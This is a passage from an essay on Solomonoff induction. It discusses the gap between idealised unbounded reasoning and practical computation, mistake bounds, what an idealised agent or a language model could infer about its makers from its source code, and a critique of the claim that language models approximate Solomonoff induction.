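*Unbounded analysis* also describes how the method can go wrong. Mistakes are harder to catch because nobody can run the program. A theorist may simplify away what made the problem difficult, or name it without defining it. For example, it is easy to write that a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "goodness", but anyone who tries to code this will soon find that nobody has explained how to calculate goodness.

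The argument about the makers' legs lacks a rule for finding the makers in an arbitrary world, and it doesn't specify the reference machine. Unlimited computation doesn't supply either one.

In the discussion of the dialogue, a reader argued that Shannon had done more than Blaine's comparison suggests. Shannon described how a machine could play perfect chess by searching a game tree with roughly 10<sup>120</sup> variations. But he also described how it could play fairly well by looking a few moves ahead and estimating who was winning, which was nearly possible with the machines of his time. Solomonoff's theory has no such practical version. The reader thought that even a version restricted to programs below some maximum length would either be too limited to be useful or require more computation than the universe could have performed so far.

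The same reader divided progress on a problem into stages according to the computing power a solution needs:

- none that anyone can specify, because nobody has a solution
- an infinite amount
- a finite but absurdly large amount
- as much as a computer made from the whole universe could provide
- thousands of times more than people have
- a realistic amount

Each move from one stage to the next may require a major new idea. Solomonoff's theory takes us from no solution to one that needs infinite computation. Another reader thought this was too pessimistic and offered the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences as a tiny but useful version of Solomonoff's method. People type in a few numbers, and it finds known rules that produce them.

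A practical solution may also look nothing like the ideal one. A third reader gave the example of sorting a list by trying every possible order until one is correct. Ten names have about 3.6 million orders, and a hundred names have about 10<sup>158</sup>. An ordinary sorting method sorts a hundred names with fewer than 700 comparisons, and it doesn't search through orders. Someone replied that the wasteful method is still better than not knowing what it means for a list to be sorted. That seems fair, but it is a modest defence, because the ideal method specifies which answer is correct and somebody still has to discover a feasible way to find it.

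Philosophers of science often distinguish idealisations by whether people can remove them gradually. A physicist can start with a ball rolling on a frictionless slope, then add friction, then air resistance, and get closer to the real ball's motion each time. Solomonoff's theory doesn't allow this in the same way, because nobody can generally tell how far an approximation is from the exact prior.

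Philosophers debate a related question, whether rules for ideal thinkers apply to limited ones. A logically omniscient agent would be certain of every digit of π, including those nobody has calculated. A person asked for one of those uncalculated digits should give each possible answer a probability of about 10%. Someone who imitated the ideal agent's certainty by picking a digit and becoming sure of it would be wrong nine times out of ten. So a limited reasoner can become worse by resembling the ideal in only one respect. The approximations of the universal prior that are close on average but predict some sources very badly are a mathematical example of this problem.

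### Which conclusions carry over

It would be useful to have a rule for moving from the idealised agent to a real system that reads the same file. Here is one, which assumes that both interpret the claim in the same way:

| Result for the idealised agent | Consequence for the real system |
|---|---|
| Given everything the real system already knows, the file is equally probable whether the claim is true or false | The system can't learn about the claim from the file |
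| The agent believes the claim only because of its prior | None, unless there is some reason for the system to share that prior |
| The file persuades the agent of a true claim | The evidence exists, but the system may never manage to use it |
| The agent reaches a false conclusion | A system with better background knowledge might still get it right |

Only the result in the first row rules anything out for a real system, and it holds however clever the system is. The system could still give the right answer if it had read about its makers elsewhere.

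The words "given everything the real system already knows" are necessary because background knowledge can make an otherwise meaningless file informative. For example, a system that already has the key can recover a picture from an encrypted file that might be meaningless to a system without it.

The idealised agent's success does not show how hard an inference would be for a real system. The agent can recover the secret seed of a pseudorandom generator as easily as it can run a simple drawing routine, but a real system might never recover the seed. Showing that a real system could make an inference requires describing a method that finishes in a reasonable time or demonstrating a system that does it.

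It may seem odd that a limited system could succeed where an unlimited one fails. But the idealised agent starts with a prior that knows nothing in particular about our world, and it may take a lot of data to overcome this. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, quote a standard bound on how many mistakes it makes along the way. If a computable process with a description length of *K* bits generates the data, the expected total of the agent's squared errors, over an infinite sequence of predictions, is at most

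½ × ln 2 × *K*, plus a constant.

That comes to about 0.35 for each bit of the description. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347 plus the constant. This is small over a billion predictions, but the squared error of one prediction is never more than 1, so the agent could get the first 300 completely wrong without exceeding the bound. A much simpler system that already knew the process would predict it as well as possible from the start.

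The difference can be very large for a trained network. A language model with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up to 160 billion bits to describe. The Solomonoff prior is guaranteed only to need at most about that many bits more than the model to encode the same data. The long source file in the earlier example had a bare description of 8 million bits, so the guarantee is useless there. Perhaps the language model could encode that file in 4 million bits, because it was trained on so much other code, while the idealised agent would need 7.9 million.

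The language model's advantage comes from having had more data, not from reasoning better. If the idealised agent had received the same training text first, it would probably do at least about as well. But the thought experiment gives the agent only one file, so a limited system with relevant data can easily do better.

### What language models bring to the code

A language model has learned about human legs from its training text, so it can say that its programmers almost certainly have two without seeing its source code. In the invented calculation about round numbers, the idealised agent finished with a probability of 22.5%. If a language model starts at 99.9%, the round numbers can barely raise that probability.

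So current systems differ from the one in the thought experiment, and withholding their source code would not keep them ignorant of human anatomy. Their code might still contain information that is new to them, because a model's training text stops at some date and a later file could mention a benchmark or a rival system that didn't exist then. The example of other AI projects therefore remains relevant to real systems, while the example of legs is mostly of theoretical interest.

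Wan and Mei claim a closer connection between language models and the ideal. They describe a family of programs that reproduce a text *x* and then continue it. Each program contains the model's parameters, a compressed version of *x*, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed that determines the continuation. The sum of these programs' Solomonoff weights is a computable prior, which can't be greater than the Solomonoff prior because it counts only some of the programs. As training improves the model's predictions, the compressed text gets shorter and the sum increases. Wan and Mei conclude that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior, and that predicting the next word approximates Solomonoff induction.

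An important step in the proof moves the model's weights out of the programs and into the reference machine, just as the biped world was built into a machine. For a model with 10 billion weights, this would leave 160 billion bits out of the programs' length, and those bits contain most of what the model has learned from its training text. The step is legitimate because the theory allows any universal machine, but the same programs would have negligible prior weight on a machine that nobody had adapted to the model.

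The result about predicting the next word is also less informative than it sounds. After rescaling, the prior that Wan and Mei construct gives approximately the same probabilities as the language model they started with. If the same construction were applied to a model that had learned nothing and guessed every word at random, it would give back the random guesses, so it doesn't show that either model is close to the Solomonoff prior. The comparison holds only in a more general sense, in that training rewards a model for finding patterns that compress its data, and Solomonoff's method also favours short descriptions.

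Readers of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* had a similar argument about neural networks in general. One claimed that the usual way of training them is a good approximation to Solomonoff induction, because a wide network contains a vast number of smaller circuits and training can test many of them at once. Another objected that a network of fixed size can add 1 only to numbers up to some limit, while a very short program can do it for numbers of any length. Extra memory would raise that limit, but it wouldn't show that training finds the short program when there is one, or gives it the weight that Solomonoff's formula would.

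Experiments with code suggest that what a model can infer from slight cues depends heavily on the examples it can compare them with. In the authorship studies, language models could often identify a programmer from one labelled example, but they did little better than guessing when Barkhordar and Thapa asked them to recognise code the models had written, without giving them any examples.

The two tasks differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the value of reference examples. Even so, a real system's success with labelled examples is poor evidence that the idealised agent could do the same with only its source code.
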